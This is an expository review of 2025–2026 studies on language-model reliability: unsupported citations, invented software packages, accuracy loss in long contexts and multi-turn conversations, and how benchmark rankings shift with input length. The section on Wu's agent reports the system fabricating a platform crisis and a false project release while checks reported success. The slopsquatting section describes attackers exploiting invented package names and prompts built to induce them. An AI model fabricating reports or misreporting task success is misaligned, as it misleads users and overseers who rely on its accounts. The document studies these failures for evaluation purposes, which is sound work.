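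A working link can still lead to a page that does not support the claim. Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, had 14 models research 130 questions and write reports with links, then had another model compare each claim with the page cited for it. For the 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, at least 94% of the links worked. But the cited page supported only 39% of the claims by GPT-5 mini and 77% of those by Claude Opus 4.5, which did best.

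The true rates of support may be higher. Onweller and colleagues counted a claim as unsupported whenever the judge was unsure. They also applied a link at the end of a passage to every earlier sentence that had no link of its own, though some of those sentences may not have been based on that page.

### Software packages that do not exist

Programmers install packages, which are ready-made pieces of software, by name from a public registry. If a model recommends a package that does not exist, an attacker can register that name and publish malware under it. Anyone who then follows the recommendation installs the malware. Security researchers call this attack slopsquatting.

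Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, gave five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek V3.2, about 40,000 programming questions each. In the revised results of November 2026, 3.6% to 5.0% of the packages mentioned did not exist, depending on the model. Spracklen and colleagues had earlier put the same questions to older models and found average rates of 5.2% for commercial models and 21.7% for open ones. The best models of 2026 are no better than the best of 2024, which also had a rate of 3.6%, but DeepSeek, the only open model Churilov tested, does about as well as the commercial ones.

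The method of checking changes the result here too. Python code often refers to a package by a different name from the one used to install it. Raj and Sahu (2026) point out in *Names Can Hurt* that "import cv2" is correct code for a package called opencv-python. Churilov's earlier versions counted many such names as inventions. Removing them, along with packages that already existed and names no registry would accept, lowered every model's rate of invented packages by about a fifth.

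All five models invented the same 104 package names, so agreement between models does not prove that a package exists. Agreement is a good sign for academic references. In Naser's data, the databases contained a match for 95.6% of the titles that three or more models gave, but for only 16.5% of those that a single model gave. Churilov suggests that the models learned the same false package names from the same tutorials, which may refer to a package by an informal name. Ansari found a similar case among the NeurIPS references, where a nonexistent paper had already appeared in the reference list of an earlier preprint.

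Attackers do not seem to be exploiting the names quickly. Of 2,282 invented names, 25 were registered within about six months, and at least one of those contained malware. The models also recommended at least 23 names that had hosted malware before the registries removed it.

The wording of a request may affect how often packages are invented more than the choice of model does. Raj and Sahu tested coding models that run on a user's own computer. The models invented packages in 0% to 10% of routine requests, but in 40% to 73% of requests designed to make them do so.

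### Does a longer context make it worse?

None of the audits so far varied how much text the model had to read. Onweller and colleagues came closest in a second experiment, which limited two models to between 2 and 150 tool calls, such as web searches. More calls bring more pages into the context. The table shows the share of claims that the cited page supported.

| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
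|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 45.9% | 74.4% |
| 50 | 38.0% | 61.2% |
| 100 | 37.2% | 58.7% |
| 150 | 16.7% | 57.9% |

GPT-5.4 lost 62 percentage points and Claude Opus 4.6 lost 22. Throughout, more than 92% of links worked and led to a page on the right subject. More searching therefore made these models worse at matching claims to the pages that supported them, but did not lead them to invent many links.

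Onweller and colleagues attribute the decline to information overload, but other things changed along with the amount of text. A model that has seen more pages can make more detailed claims, which are harder to support. It may also write longer passages with a single link at the end, and the scoring rule would then count more sentences as unsupported even if the model read each page equally well. More than half of GPT-5.4's decline came between 2 and 10 calls, when its context was probably still far from full.

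The samples may also have been small. At 50 calls, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 98.0% for working links and 61.2% for supported claims, exactly what 48 and 30 out of 49 citations would give. A sample of that size has a margin of error of about 14 points. GPT-5.4's decline is too large for sampling error to explain, but the smaller differences in the table mean little.

Links may also be misplaced because some research systems divide the work among several models. One model reads the pages, and another writes the report from its notes. A reference can be misplaced in this handover even when every context is short. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) traced errors through three such systems. In the two with stronger models, the most common error shifted from invented content in the early steps to wrong citations by the coordinating model.

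Other researchers varied the number of references a model had to write. *GhostCite* (2026) asked 13 models for 10, 20 or 30 references at a time and found no consistent link between the number requested and the rate of hallucination. In a preliminary test, Niimi did see more invented references when asking for many at once, and so asked for only five, but gives no figures for the test. Both studies varied the length of the answer, so they provide little evidence about the effect of a long input.

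The invented page and table numbers are not evidence that longer contexts cause errors either. Martin-Boyle and colleagues report many false references when a question covered several papers, but they used Mixtral 8x7B, an older open model, and kept every prompt under 8,000 tokens. They supplied at most about 60 sentences, each labelled with the paper's title, the section and a sentence number. The labels did not include page numbers, so the model had little information to base them on. Developers can prevent some of these errors by including page numbers in the text.

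Only one of ten scientists spotted invented details in a citation when reading without guidance, even though the answers were about their own papers. At least five did when they had a checklist.

None of these studies isolates the effect of context length on fabricated references. To do so, a tester could give a model the same ten papers at every context length, with page and table numbers in the text. The model would have to cite support for the same 20 statements, naming the authors, title, page and any table for each. The papers would not support two of the statements, and the model should say so.

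Only the rest of the context would change. The first version would add nothing, the second would add 500,000 tokens of unrelated text, and the third would add 500,000 tokens of other papers on the same subject. The tester would count the four kinds of error separately. If length alone causes errors, they should increase in the second version. If competition from similar papers causes them, they should increase mainly in the third, where the model can confuse the papers' authors, pages and findings.

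Such a test needs many references, because invented ones may be rare. To reliably detect a rise in invented references from 2% to 4%, the tester would need about 1,140 references in each version, or 57 replies with 20 references each. The tester would actually need more, because errors within one reply are unlikely to be independent.

Testing how well a model recalls references from memory requires a separate run, in which the model receives no papers and has to recommend some on a given subject, with and without 500,000 tokens of unrelated text before the request. Ponnusamy and colleagues found that about 20,000 tokens of unrelated text hardly affected answers to easy general-knowledge questions, so models may still cite famous papers correctly. Obscure papers would be a harder test because models already get them wrong more often.

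## Long conversations and agent sessions

Unlike a document, which is finished before the model receives it, a session keeps growing, and the model writes part of it. For example, the model might tell the employee that the Halden contract requires 90 days' notice, a figure from the old draft, before the employee uploads the signed contract. The context then contains the correct period, but also the earlier reply that contradicts it, which the model receives again with every new message. Instructions accumulate too, so "Draft a letter ending the contract" stays in the conversation after the employee has decided to renew.

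Agents reread far more old text than chat assistants do. OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to models from many companies, analyses its own traffic in *Cache is Crucial* (2026). In September 2026, just under 90% of agents' tokens were cached, meaning the provider had already processed them in an earlier request. Output and reasoning made up about 1%. Caching makes repeated text cheaper but does not remove it from the context.

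Much of the text in an agent's context is out of date or irrelevant. *Context rot in AI agents*, a guide from the software consultancy Thoughtworks, mentions theories the agent has already ruled out, plans it has since revised, and hundreds of lines of test output of which only a few matter.

### One instruction in several messages

The best-known experiment on conversations used mostly short ones. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) gave 15 models the same tasks both as one complete instruction and in pieces over several messages. In one arithmetic problem, a boy called Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour while 2 melt every 15 minutes, and the model has to work out how long he will need to have 60. In the split version, the first message contains only the question of how long it will be before Jay is ready for the snowball fight. Later messages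 add the hourly rate, the target and the melting, one at a time.

Laban and colleagues split 600 instructions this way. GPT-4o mini simulated the user and chose which piece to reveal next. The researchers ran each instruction ten times per model and setting, for a total of more than 200,000 conversations. The table shows the scores, out of 100, for two of the strongest models.

| Task | GPT-4.1, one message | GPT-4.1, several | Gemini 2.5 Pro, one message | Gemini 2.5 Pro, several |
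|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python functions | 96.6 | 72.6 | 97.4 | 68.1 |
| Database queries | 93.0 | 46.0 | 97.3 | 43.8 |
| Commands to other software | 94.7 | 62.9 | 97.8 | 36.3 |
| School arithmetic | 91.7 | 70.7 | 90.2 | 64.3 |
| Captions for tables | 54.6 | 28.6 | 54.8 | 46.2 |
| Summaries of documents | 26.5 | 13.3 | 31.2 | 24.9 |

Every model did worse on every task when the instruction was split, with an average relative loss of 39%. The paper also describes a 25-point fall, from 90% to 65%, but its own results don't support those figures. Even Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model with complete instructions, averaged only 78 across the six tasks, and 47 when the instructions were split.

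Rewording explains little of the loss. When the models received all the pieces as a list in one message, they kept 95.1% of their original score on average.

Length also explains little of the problem. Only the summary task had long inputs, of several tens of thousands of tokens, but models also did worse on the other five tasks. In a smaller experiment with GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, splitting an instruction into two messages was enough to cause the problem, and splitting it into as many as eight made little further difference. The result therefore shows the effect of spreading information over a conversation, not how much accuracy a model loses after 100,000 tokens of chat.

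Splitting a task across several messages does not by itself reduce accuracy. The same two models also translated ten German sentences into English, two per message. GPT-4o scored 40.9 this way and 35.9 when it received the whole text at once. Earlier translations remain valid when a new sentence arrives, but learning that Jay's snowballs melt changes the answer to that problem.

Models could do better or worse in real conversations than in these simulated ones. The simulated user never changed its request or left out a necessary detail, which made the task easier. Laban and colleagues add in the 2026 conference version that they scored each split conversation by its best answer, while a model given the complete instruction had only one attempt. But nobody told the models that more information was coming, and a considerate person might have.

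### Early answers that stay in the conversation

Laban and colleagues found that models tended to answer too early in a conversation and then rely too heavily on those answers. For example, a model told that Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour and wants 60 can already answer "three hours". If the user mentions only later that some snowballs melt, so that Jay gains just 12 an hour, the correct answer becomes five hours and the model has to discard a complete solution. Models also gave too much weight to the first and last messages, and their long replies introduced assumptions that were later hard to separate from what the user had asked for.

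Reasoning before answering did not help. The two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek R1, lost about as much accuracy as the other models, and their replies were 33% longer on average.

Laban and colleagues conclude that conversation reduces models' reliability more than their capability. They define aptitude as the 90th percentile of each instruction's ten scores, and unreliability as the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles. Splitting the instructions lowered aptitude by about 15% and raised unreliability by 112%.

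These measures separate aptitude from unreliability poorly on the four tasks that a model can only pass or fail. A problem that a model solves in eight of ten runs scores 100 on both measures, but so does one that it solves in only two, so a fall from eight correct runs to two would change neither score. The average score is a better guide to what users lose.

The variation between runs is still real, and lowering the temperature does not remove it. With complete instructions, GPT-4o's unreliability fell from 17.8 to 2.8 when the temperature went from 1 to 0. With split instructions, it was still about 30 at temperature 0, even when the simulated user's temperature was also 0. One different word in an early reply can change the rest of the conversation.

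### The 2026 retest

Laban's team has since repeated the test on models from GPT-5 onward. According to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*, the loss shrank from 39% to 33%, and some models lost only 10 to 20% on Python tasks. Provenance Brief (2026), which summarised the article on 28 February, mentions GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.6. The headline's "up to" is misleading, because the article compares the 33% with the earlier 39%, which was an average.

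The improvement may be even smaller than it looks. The 39% loss compares split instructions with the original ones, but The Decoder describes the comparison as being with a single message that lists all the pieces. Against that list, the 2025 models lost about 36%. If the 33% figure uses the same baseline, the gain since 2025 is about 3 points instead of 6.

Wizwand's *Multi-turn conversation performance on Average*, a collection of benchmark results, lists scores from February 2026 for models given instructions all at once and split across several turns. GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, fell from 86.9 to 53.6 when the instructions were split, a relative loss of 38%. The newer DeepSeek V3.2 started higher but lost a similar share, falling from 94.7 to 60.8, or 36%.

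### A rule from the first message

A model can break an early rule without having lost track of it. In *The lighthouse*, the pseudonymous blogger EshAlora (2026) told 19 models to end every reply with the line "LOG SEALED", whatever happened, even if the user later asked them to stop. A 30-message story followed, with eight attempts to make the models drop the line. In message 28, the user stepped out of the story, said the test was over and asked the models to drop the rule.

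Thirteen models refused. Claude Opus 5 complied, but its reply listed the earlier attempts it had resisted, so it evidently still had access to the history. EshAlora rightly points out that the model had not forgotten. It gave priority to the newer of two conflicting instructions, which is what most users want when they change their minds. A test that counts only missing lines would record this as a memory failure. EshAlora did only 20 runs in all, too few to compare individual models.

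### Repeating, restarting and summarising

If old attempts mislead the model, restating the task should help. Laban and colleagues tried this with two models on the four pass-or-fail tasks.

| How the model received the task | GPT-4o mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Original instruction | 86.8 | 93.0 |
| All pieces in one message | 84.4 | 90.9 |
| One new piece per message | 50.4 | 59.1 |
| One new piece per message, earlier pieces repeated each time | 61.8 | 65.3 |
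| One new piece per message, then all pieces repeated at the end | 66.5 | 76.6 |

Repeating everything at the end recovered about half of the loss. As in the second row, the last message the model receives contains every piece of the task, but here it follows a failed conversation. With that conversation in context, GPT-4o scored 14 points lower than in the second row, and GPT-4o mini 18 points lower. This is some of the clearest evidence that a model's earlier replies do harm, because missing information cannot explain the difference.

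Repeating the earlier pieces in every message is more practical, since nobody knows in advance which message will be the last. Laban and colleagues estimate that this recovers 15 to 20% of the loss. In their figures, GPT-4o falls within that range at 18%, but GPT-4o mini recovered 31%.

The researchers advise users to start a new conversation when one goes wrong. The user can first ask the model to consolidate everything it has been told, then paste the result into the new chat. The second row of the table gives an optimistic estimate of how well this could work, because the researchers supplied a complete list of the requirements. In a conversation that has already gone wrong, the model might leave out a requirement or include an assumption it had made.

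Wizwand also lists results for a method called Experience-Driven Mediator, which raised DeepSeek V3.2's score from 60.8 to 81.9 and GPT-4o mini's from 53.6 to 73.9. The method recovered a little over 60% of each model's loss.

Users can seldom restate everything by hand in long agent sessions, so software shortens the history instead. In a guide for developers, OpenAI describes trimming, which removes old messages, and compression, which replaces them with a summary. It claims that these techniques keep an old plan from overriding the current request and make tool calls more accurate. Both claims are plausible, given how failed attempts affected GPT-4o. But trimming removes any rule or fact that appears only in the old messages, and a summary keeps only what the model selected as important when writing it.

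Repeated summaries can lose many of the details in a session. Suppose a session has ten requirements, and each summary has an independent 98% chance of preserving each one. After five summaries, 90% of the requirements survive on average, but the chance that all ten survive is only 36%. The agent could then do most of the job correctly and still violate one of the user's requirements.

A summary can also make an error harder to detect. If the model misread the old draft and the summary records "Halden notice period: 90 days", the next session has neither the draft nor the reasoning behind the figure, so the figure looks like an established fact. Recording the source next to each value would help, as would leaving the files where the agent can reopen them.

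In *Don't trust large context windows*, the developer Garrit (2026) objects to automatic summaries for a related reason. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, summarises a session only once it is long, so the model writing the summary may already be working badly. Garrit prefers to write a specification and give it to a new session. A person then decides what to keep, but this takes time, and Garrit did not measure the benefit.

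### Errors that became news

Wu (2026), in *When Errors Become Narratives*, studied what happens when software puts the wrong material into a model's context. Wu's own personal assistant is an agent system that runs about 40 scheduled jobs, mostly with a Qwen3 model, and sends the results to Wu's phone. Between April and June 2026, Wu documented 22 incidents in which something in the system failed while every automatic check reported success. Four of them were fabrications, and Wu traces all four to wrong material in the context.

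In the first, a malformed character caused requests to fail, and a logging mistake saved the error messages as research findings. A model assigned to find themes in those findings produced a confident analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis", which the system delivered as a routine report. The fix was to send diagnostic messages to a separate channel, which required changing a few characters in the code.

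In the second, the system saved an automatic alert in the chat history as though the assistant had written it. Wu asked an unrelated question 36 minutes later, and the reply included instructions for giving a scheduling program access to the whole disk. In another case, the model received a list of recent papers that matched Wu's interests. It produced an announcement that Wu's project had been released to the public, with an internal version number and an invented source. The papers were genuine, but the context included no explanation of why they were there.

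The remaining case is different because no model fabricated anything. The call to the model failed, and a simple script filled the weekly review with leftover headings and recorded that a model had written it. Wu's claim that the model behaved as trained in all four cases can therefore apply to only three.

The study's great strength is that Wu could trace each error from its origin to the false report, which an audit of finished answers cannot do. However, it covers only one system, and the incidents were classified by Wu and Claude, which helped build that system. Four in 22 is not a fabrication rate, because Wu included only failures that had gone unnoticed for a time and had been fully investigated. Context length also plays no part in the explanation of any of them. A short context containing only error messages could have produced the same false crisis.

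Wu later labelled the sources of inserted text and added explicit warnings against invention. In one job, the targeted kinds of unsupported claim fell by 53 to 92%. There was no comparison group, and other parts of the system changed over the same period, so the labels may not account for the whole drop. People discovered about 70% of the 22 incidents by reading the output and noticing that something was wrong.

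An agent's own notes can also cause trouble. Wu's agent wrote "task complete" in a file called HEARTBEAT.md, which the surrounding software treated as a control file. Any text in it triggered an instruction to reply with a bare acknowledgement if nothing needed attention. The software deleted these acknowledgements before sending replies, so every message from the user went unanswered for 13 hours.

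### What field reports can show

User reports have been a good source of problems to test. Chroma's study began when its author read the records of coding agents and noticed that, late in a task, they repeated the same mistakes and lost important earlier information. Such records show that an agent went wrong, and often when, but the cause is hard to isolate because many things change together as a session grows. The context gets longer, failed attempts accumulate, files go out of date, and the work may get harder because the agent has already fixed the easy bugs.

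A threshold based on experience is therefore hard to interpret. Garrit, following a video, says the "dumb zone" starts at around 100,000 tokens whatever the window size, and cites RULER and Chroma as evidence of a decline. RULER found no such common limit. A coding agent at 100,000 tokens also has a long record of its own mistakes in its context.

Some articles give a cause without any record to support it. In *Long-running AI agents quietly drop compliance rules*, the consultant Anand (2026) describes a hypothetical agent that loses its rules on the ninth day of a job. Anand first says that the rules leave the model's "active memory", but later attributes the loss to diluted attention. These are different faults. If software has cut the rules from the context, a larger window or a reminder in every request would fix the problem, and an engineer could confirm the cause by reading the request.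 If the rules are still there, the engineer would have to test whether the model can use them. Anand's main recommendation, to have ordinary software check each action against the rules, would work in either case.

People often find that a fresh session works better, but this is also weaker evidence that long contexts do harm than it seems. People abandon sessions that are going badly, and results vary so much between runs that a second attempt would do better on average even if the old context had done no harm.

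Developers could separate these causes by replaying a real session from the point just before it failed. They would run the next step 50 times with the full history, 50 times without the failed attempts, and 50 times with neutral text of the same length in place of those attempts. If only the full history produced the failure, the old attempts would be the cause. If the neutral text produced it as often, length would be the likelier cause. If the agent failed equally often in all three versions, the step was probably difficult in itself.

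## Whether rankings on short prompts predict reliability on long ones

A buyer who picks a model from a public leaderboard assumes that the models will rank in the same order on the buyer's own work. If long contexts lower every model's score by 20 points, all of the models become less reliable, but their order and the best choice stay the same. The leaderboard is a poor guide when models change places because users' inputs are longer, contain more passages that resemble the evidence, or more often lack the evidence needed to answer.

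Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *100-LongBench*, point to a ranking in the RULER scores that reverses as the context grows. Llama 3.1 70B beat Yi-34B at every length from 4,000 to 64,000 tokens, but scored 10.7 points below it at 128,000. Adding distractors can also reverse a ranking. In Gupta and colleagues' contract test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 beat Qwen3-32B by about 2 points when the context held only the right passage, but trailed it by 5.5 points when the context also held four similar passages.

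In Roig's March study, the ranking of two models depends on how many of the questions have no answer in the documents. With a 32K context, Llama 4 Maverick answered 96.7% of the single-document questions correctly, and GLM 4.5 Air 91.1%. On probe questions, which have no answer in the documents, GLM 4.5 Air responded correctly 94.3% of the time and Maverick 71.3%. If 10% of a user's questions had no answer in the documents, Maverick would give more correct responses overall, 94.2% against 91.4%. At 20% the two would be about level, and at 40% GLM 4.5 Air would lead by 92.3% to 86.6%.

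### What a general leaderboard measures

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests and compares models, publishes a widely quoted ranking called the Intelligence Index. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, version 5.0.1, current in late November 2026, combines nine tests. They fall into three groups by the kind of input:

| Kind of test | Weight | Input |
|---|---|---|
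| Agent tasks in office work, programming and science | 60% | Grows as the agent works |
| Exam, research and factual questions | 35% | The question alone |
| Questions about long PDF documents | 5% | About 46 pages on average |

The index has therefore moved well beyond short prompts, but only one of its nine tests, GDP.pdf, puts a long document directly into the context. If a page has 500 to 750 tokens, the average GDP.pdf task has roughly 23,000 to 35,000 tokens of text, about as much as the shortest context in RIKER.

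GDP.pdf is also strict, because a reply earns credit only if it meets all of a task's criteria, of which there are about 13. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) put GPT-6 Astra first with 33.2%, ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol with 28.2% and Claude Fable 5.1 with 26.2%. These gaps may come from small differences in how often the models meet each criterion. If the criteria were independent, a model that met each one 92% of the time would score 34%, and one that met each 90% of the time would score 25%.

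Long documents recently counted for more. In version 4.3, also from September, Artificial Analysis gave 10% of the total to GDP.pdf and 5% to AA-LCR, a separate test of reasoning over long contexts. The current version reduces GDP.pdf to 5% and drops AA-LCR. An index for finance work, described in Artificial Analysis' *Methodik der Fähigkeitsindizes*, also gives long documents only 5%, although filings and deal documents run to hundreds of pages.

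Agent tasks now make up much of the index. In June 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) described version 4.1 as a shift toward agentic work. Version 4.0 had earlier replaced popular tests. VentureBeat reported that the leading models had become too good to tell apart on those tests.

Agent tasks can produce very long contexts. In Terminal-Bench 4.0, which counts for 10%, an agent may take up to 500 steps and receives its full, unsummarised transcript at each one. A low score could therefore reflect context rot or a hard programming problem, and the single pass rate doesn't show which.

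The index does reward abstention through AA-Omniscience, a set of 3,000 factual questions posed without any documents. Accuracy on these questions makes up 10% of the index, and the rate at which a model avoids false answers makes up another 5%. AA-Omniscience tests whether a model abstains when it can't recall the answer, while RIKER's probes test whether it abstains when a large set of documents lacks the answer. None of the nine tests separately reports how often a model invents an answer missing from a large set of documents.

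### Eleven models at three lengths

Roig's study allows a direct check, because 11 models took the same kind of test at 32K, 128K and 200K. Spearman's rank correlation measures how well one order matches another. For each model, take the difference $d$ between its two ranks, square it and add up the squares. With $n$ models and no ties, the correlation is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \sum d^2}{n(n^2 - 1)}$$

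The result is 1 for identical orders, about 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for exactly opposite ones.

| Model | Rank at 32K | 128K | 200K | $d^2$, 32K to 128K | $d^2$, 32K to 200K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 Next 80B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| GLM 4.6 | 2 | 2 | 11 | 0 | 81 |
| Qwen3 Coder 480B | 3 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Qwen3 235B | 4 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Qwen3 235B FP8 | 5 | 6 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 6 | 8 | 6 | 4 | 0 |
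| GLM 4.7 | 7 | 3 | 7 | 16 | 0 |
| Qwen3 4B | 8 | 10 | 9 | 4 | 1 |
| Qwen3 30B | 9 | 7 | 5 | 4 | 16 |
| Qwen3 Coder 30B | 10 | 9 | 8 | 1 | 4 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 11 | 11 | 10 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | | | | 32 | 106 |

For 11 models, $n(n^2-1)$ is 1,320. The correlation between 32K and 128K is 1 − 192/1,320, or 0.85, and between 32K and 200K it is 1 − 636/1,320, or 0.52. GLM 4.6 contributes 81 of the 106 in the last column. If we remove it and rank the other ten again, the correlation between 32K and 200K rises to 0.90.

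The 32K scores ranked ten of the models well but did not predict how far the eleventh, GLM 4.6, would fall. A buyer who chose Qwen3 Next, the top model at 32K, would also have had the best model at 200K. A buyer who chose GLM 4.6, which was only 0.6 points behind at 32K, would have got 37.7% at 200K instead of 82.7%. The correlation does not reflect the size of that difference because it uses only the models' ranks.

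Results at 128K predict results at 200K less well than results at 32K do. The correlation between 128K and 200K is only 0.45, because GLM 4.7 rose to third place at 128K before it fell. The nine models other than the two GLM models finish in exactly the same order at 128K and 200K.

Eleven models are too few to generalise from, because a correlation of 0.52 in a sample this small is compatible with true values from about −0.1 to 0.9. The models are also closely related, since seven belong to the Qwen3 family and two of those are the same model stored at different numerical precisions.

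Across the 26 models tested at both 32K and 128K, the correlation between results at the two lengths is 0.95. But these models range from 25% to 97% accuracy at 32K, and the best and worst are easy to tell apart without a careful test. Among the ten best at 32K, the correlation drops to 0.70. GLM 4.5 ranked first at 32K but fourth at 128K, 3 points behind DeepSeek V3.1.

These results don't cover short prompts, since 32K tokens is already about 22,000 words. They show how well performance on long prompts predicts performance on even longer ones.

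### From needle tests to real tasks

*HELMET* starts from a baseline of 8,000 tokens and examines whether one kind of test predicts another. Its seven categories include questions with retrieved passages, summaries, and answers that cite their sources. For 35 models at 128,000 tokens, it compares rankings on artificial tests, such as finding a "needle" hidden in a long text, with rankings on more realistic tasks. No artificial test had an average correlation above 0.8 with the realistic tasks.

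Four of the models show how badly the basic needle test can mislead. All scores are for 128,000 tokens.

| Model | Needle test | Questions with retrieved passages | Sorting passages by relevance | Answers with citations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 36.2 | 71.1 | 59.7 | 43.6 |
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 100 | 70.2 | 50.0 | 44.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 100 | 59.5 | 14.0 | 2.9 |
| Qwen2-7B | 100 | 47.4 | 5.9 | 2.4 |

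Most models either passed the needle test perfectly or failed it completely, so it could not rank them. RULER's needle tests with similar distractors produced more varied scores and better predicted performance on realistic tasks. Questions with retrieved passages predicted that performance best, probably because every passage is related to the question. This fits the evidence that models differ more in how well they handle competing text than in how well they handle length.

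Model rankings on one realistic task did not always predict rankings on another either. Rankings on citing sources and on learning a new task from many examples had little in common with rankings on the other tasks, so a developer whose product writes reports with citations would learn little from a model's score on questions about novels.

HELMET publishes average scores for 22 of its models at both 8,000 and 128,000 tokens, and the rank correlation between the two lengths is 0.61. GPT-4 and Qwen2.5-72B moved the most, with GPT-4 falling from first place to fourteenth and Qwen2.5-72B from fourth to sixteenth. Four other models climbed six to eight places. One of them, Qwen2.5-14B-1M, which is much smaller than Qwen2.5-72B and built for inputs of a million tokens, rose from tenth to fourth. Gemini 1.5 Flash and Pro scored within a point of each other at 8,000 tokens but 12 points apart at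 128,000.

Even these changes depend on the task. GPT-4's citation score fell from 44.0 to 1.2, but its score on questions about long documents hardly changed (46.6 and 46.7). Questions about novels also get easier in one respect as the context grows, because HELMET cuts each book to the length being tested, and a longer excerpt is more likely to contain the answer. Summarising gets easier in the same way. More than half of these 22 models scored higher on summaries at 128,000 tokens than at 32,000, although AI Central cites HELMET for the claim that most models get worse at summarising past 32,000.

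These models date from early 2025 or earlier. Today's leading models may lose less accuracy at 128,000 tokens. If so, their rankings would change less at that length and more at some longer one.

### Separating ability from endurance

A model can score badly on a long test because the input is long or because the questions are hard, and these causes are difficult to tell apart in *LongBench v2* (Bai, Tu and colleagues, 2024). The test has 503 multiple-choice questions collected from nearly 100 highly educated people, with contexts from 8,000 to 2 million words. OpenAI's reasoning model o1-preview scored 57.7%, about 4 points above the human baseline.

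Each question has one natural length, and the lengths differ by subject. *Gated Differentiable Working Memory for Long-Context Language Modeling* (2026) lists median lengths of 25,000 words for questions about long dialogues and 167,000 for questions about program code. If a model does worse on code, the cause could be the subject or the length. When a context exceeds a model's window, testers shorten it, so models with different windows do not receive the same text.

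The number of questions limits how finely the test can rank models. A score near 50% has a margin of error of about 4 points on 503 questions and about 17 points on the 33 questions about structured data. Developers also do not always use the same questions. *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) gives scores on the full set and on a filtered set of 416. The filter removes 40% of the code questions and none of the dialogue questions, so a model weak on code would score higher on the filtered set.

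The original *LongBench* (2023) included a version with a more even spread of lengths, meant to separate the ability to do a task from the ability to do it in a long context. *A Controllable Examination for Long-Context Language Models* (2025) separates them more strictly. Nearly all the models it tests can solve its tasks at 2,000 tokens, apart from one task that is hard by design, so if accuracy falls on longer inputs, the added length is the main cause. Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B failed when they received the questions without the context, which confirms that they had not memorized the answers. A short version of such a test would rank all the models about equal, and every useful difference would appear only as the input grew.

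Yang and colleagues instead correct for ability afterwards. They average a model's scores at 2,000, 4,000 and 6,000 tokens to get its base ability $B$, then express the score $S_l$ at a longer length $l$ as a relative gain or loss:

$$\text{LongScore}_l = \frac{S_l - B}{B}$$

The tests covered eight kinds of task, from finding values to summarising, on four open-weight models. The last two columns average the results from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens.

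| Model | Base ability | Average score | Average LongScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 59.1 | 40.7 | −31.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 57.4 | 39.8 | −30.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44.0 | 36.3 | −17.4% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 28.7 | 20.4 | −28.8% |

The models rank in the same order by average score as by base ability, but by LongScore, Llama 3.1 8B ranks first and Qwen2.5-14B last. Yang and colleagues conclude that ordinary long-context averages mostly repeat the results of short tests. This is a fair criticism of using those averages to measure how well models stay accurate as context grows.

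A better LongScore does not necessarily make a model the better choice for a user. Llama 3.2 1B keeps a slightly larger share of its ability than Qwen2.5-14B but scores only half as high. Users need the plain score at the length of their own documents. LongScore suits developers testing whether their method of extending the context window worked. The two Qwen models were originally limited to 32,000 tokens, and Yang and colleagues extended them to 128,000 with a technique called YaRN, which may explain much of their loss.

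*LongBench Pro* (2026), the broadest of these comparisons, tested 46 models on 1,500 natural texts in English and Chinese, from 8,000 to 256,000 tokens long. It reports that optimizing a model for long contexts improves its results more than adding parameters does. The length a model could handle well also differed between the two languages, so an English ranking may not hold for Chinese documents.

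### The case for general rankings

General rankings still predict a good deal about performance on long contexts. A question with a long context requires the same knowledge and reasoning as one with a short context, so a model that cannot answer the short version will seldom answer the long one. In HELMET, the two GPT-4o and two Gemini models were among the top six at both 8,000 and 128,000 tokens. Three of the four small Phi models were in the bottom four at 8,000 tokens and remained in the bottom six at 128,000.

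A model's score at length $l$ is its base ability multiplied by the share of that ability it keeps at that length. The ranking at length $l$ therefore depends mainly on base ability when models differ widely in it, and on the share kept when they are close. Qwen3 Next and GLM 4.6 had nearly equal scores at 32K, but at 200K Qwen3 Next kept 88% of its score and GLM 4.6 kept 40%. Since models at the top of a leaderboard usually have similar scores, a general ranking is useful for drawing up a shortlist but a poor way to choose a model from it for long prompts.

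Some of the evidence for this view is circular, however. HELMET defends its rankings partly by saying that they agree with people's perception of the models. Yang and colleagues treat larger models beating smaller ones of the same family as a sign that their test is reliable. If a test is trusted because its results match the expected order, those results cannot also be used to prove that the order holds for long inputs.

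The correlations here also compare one test with another. None of these studies compares a model's benchmark rank with its error rate in a system people use at work. A company could do this by having staff check a random sample of real answers from two or three models and seeing whether the models with better benchmark scores made fewer mistakes.

### A test for one deployment

The company can first test its shortlist on its own contracts, using its request logs to choose the lengths. If half of the requests are below 20,000 tokens and one in twenty is above 180,000, it might test at 20,000, 100,000 and 200,000 tokens. Roig also recommends testing at the length a system will use and including questions that the documents cannot answer.

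Results for each context length should be reported separately, because an average can hide a large gap at one length. Averaged over the three lengths in RIKER, GLM 4.6 scores 72.2% and Llama 4 Maverick scores 70.7%, but at 200K tokens GLM 4.6 scores 24 points lower than Llama 4 Maverick.

The added text should come from the company's own search results, including contracts with other suppliers and superseded drafts, as long as a date or signature shows which version is valid. A few runs with unrelated text of the same length would show whether a poor result comes from the similar documents or from the length.

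Questions without an answer need their own score. They may be rare in practice, but if they make up only 10% of a 300-question test, there will be just 30 of them, too few to measure how often a model invents answers. The company could use 150 of each kind and then weight the two scores by how often each kind appears in its logs. The example of Maverick and GLM 4.5 Air shows that the share of questions without an answer can change which model is best.

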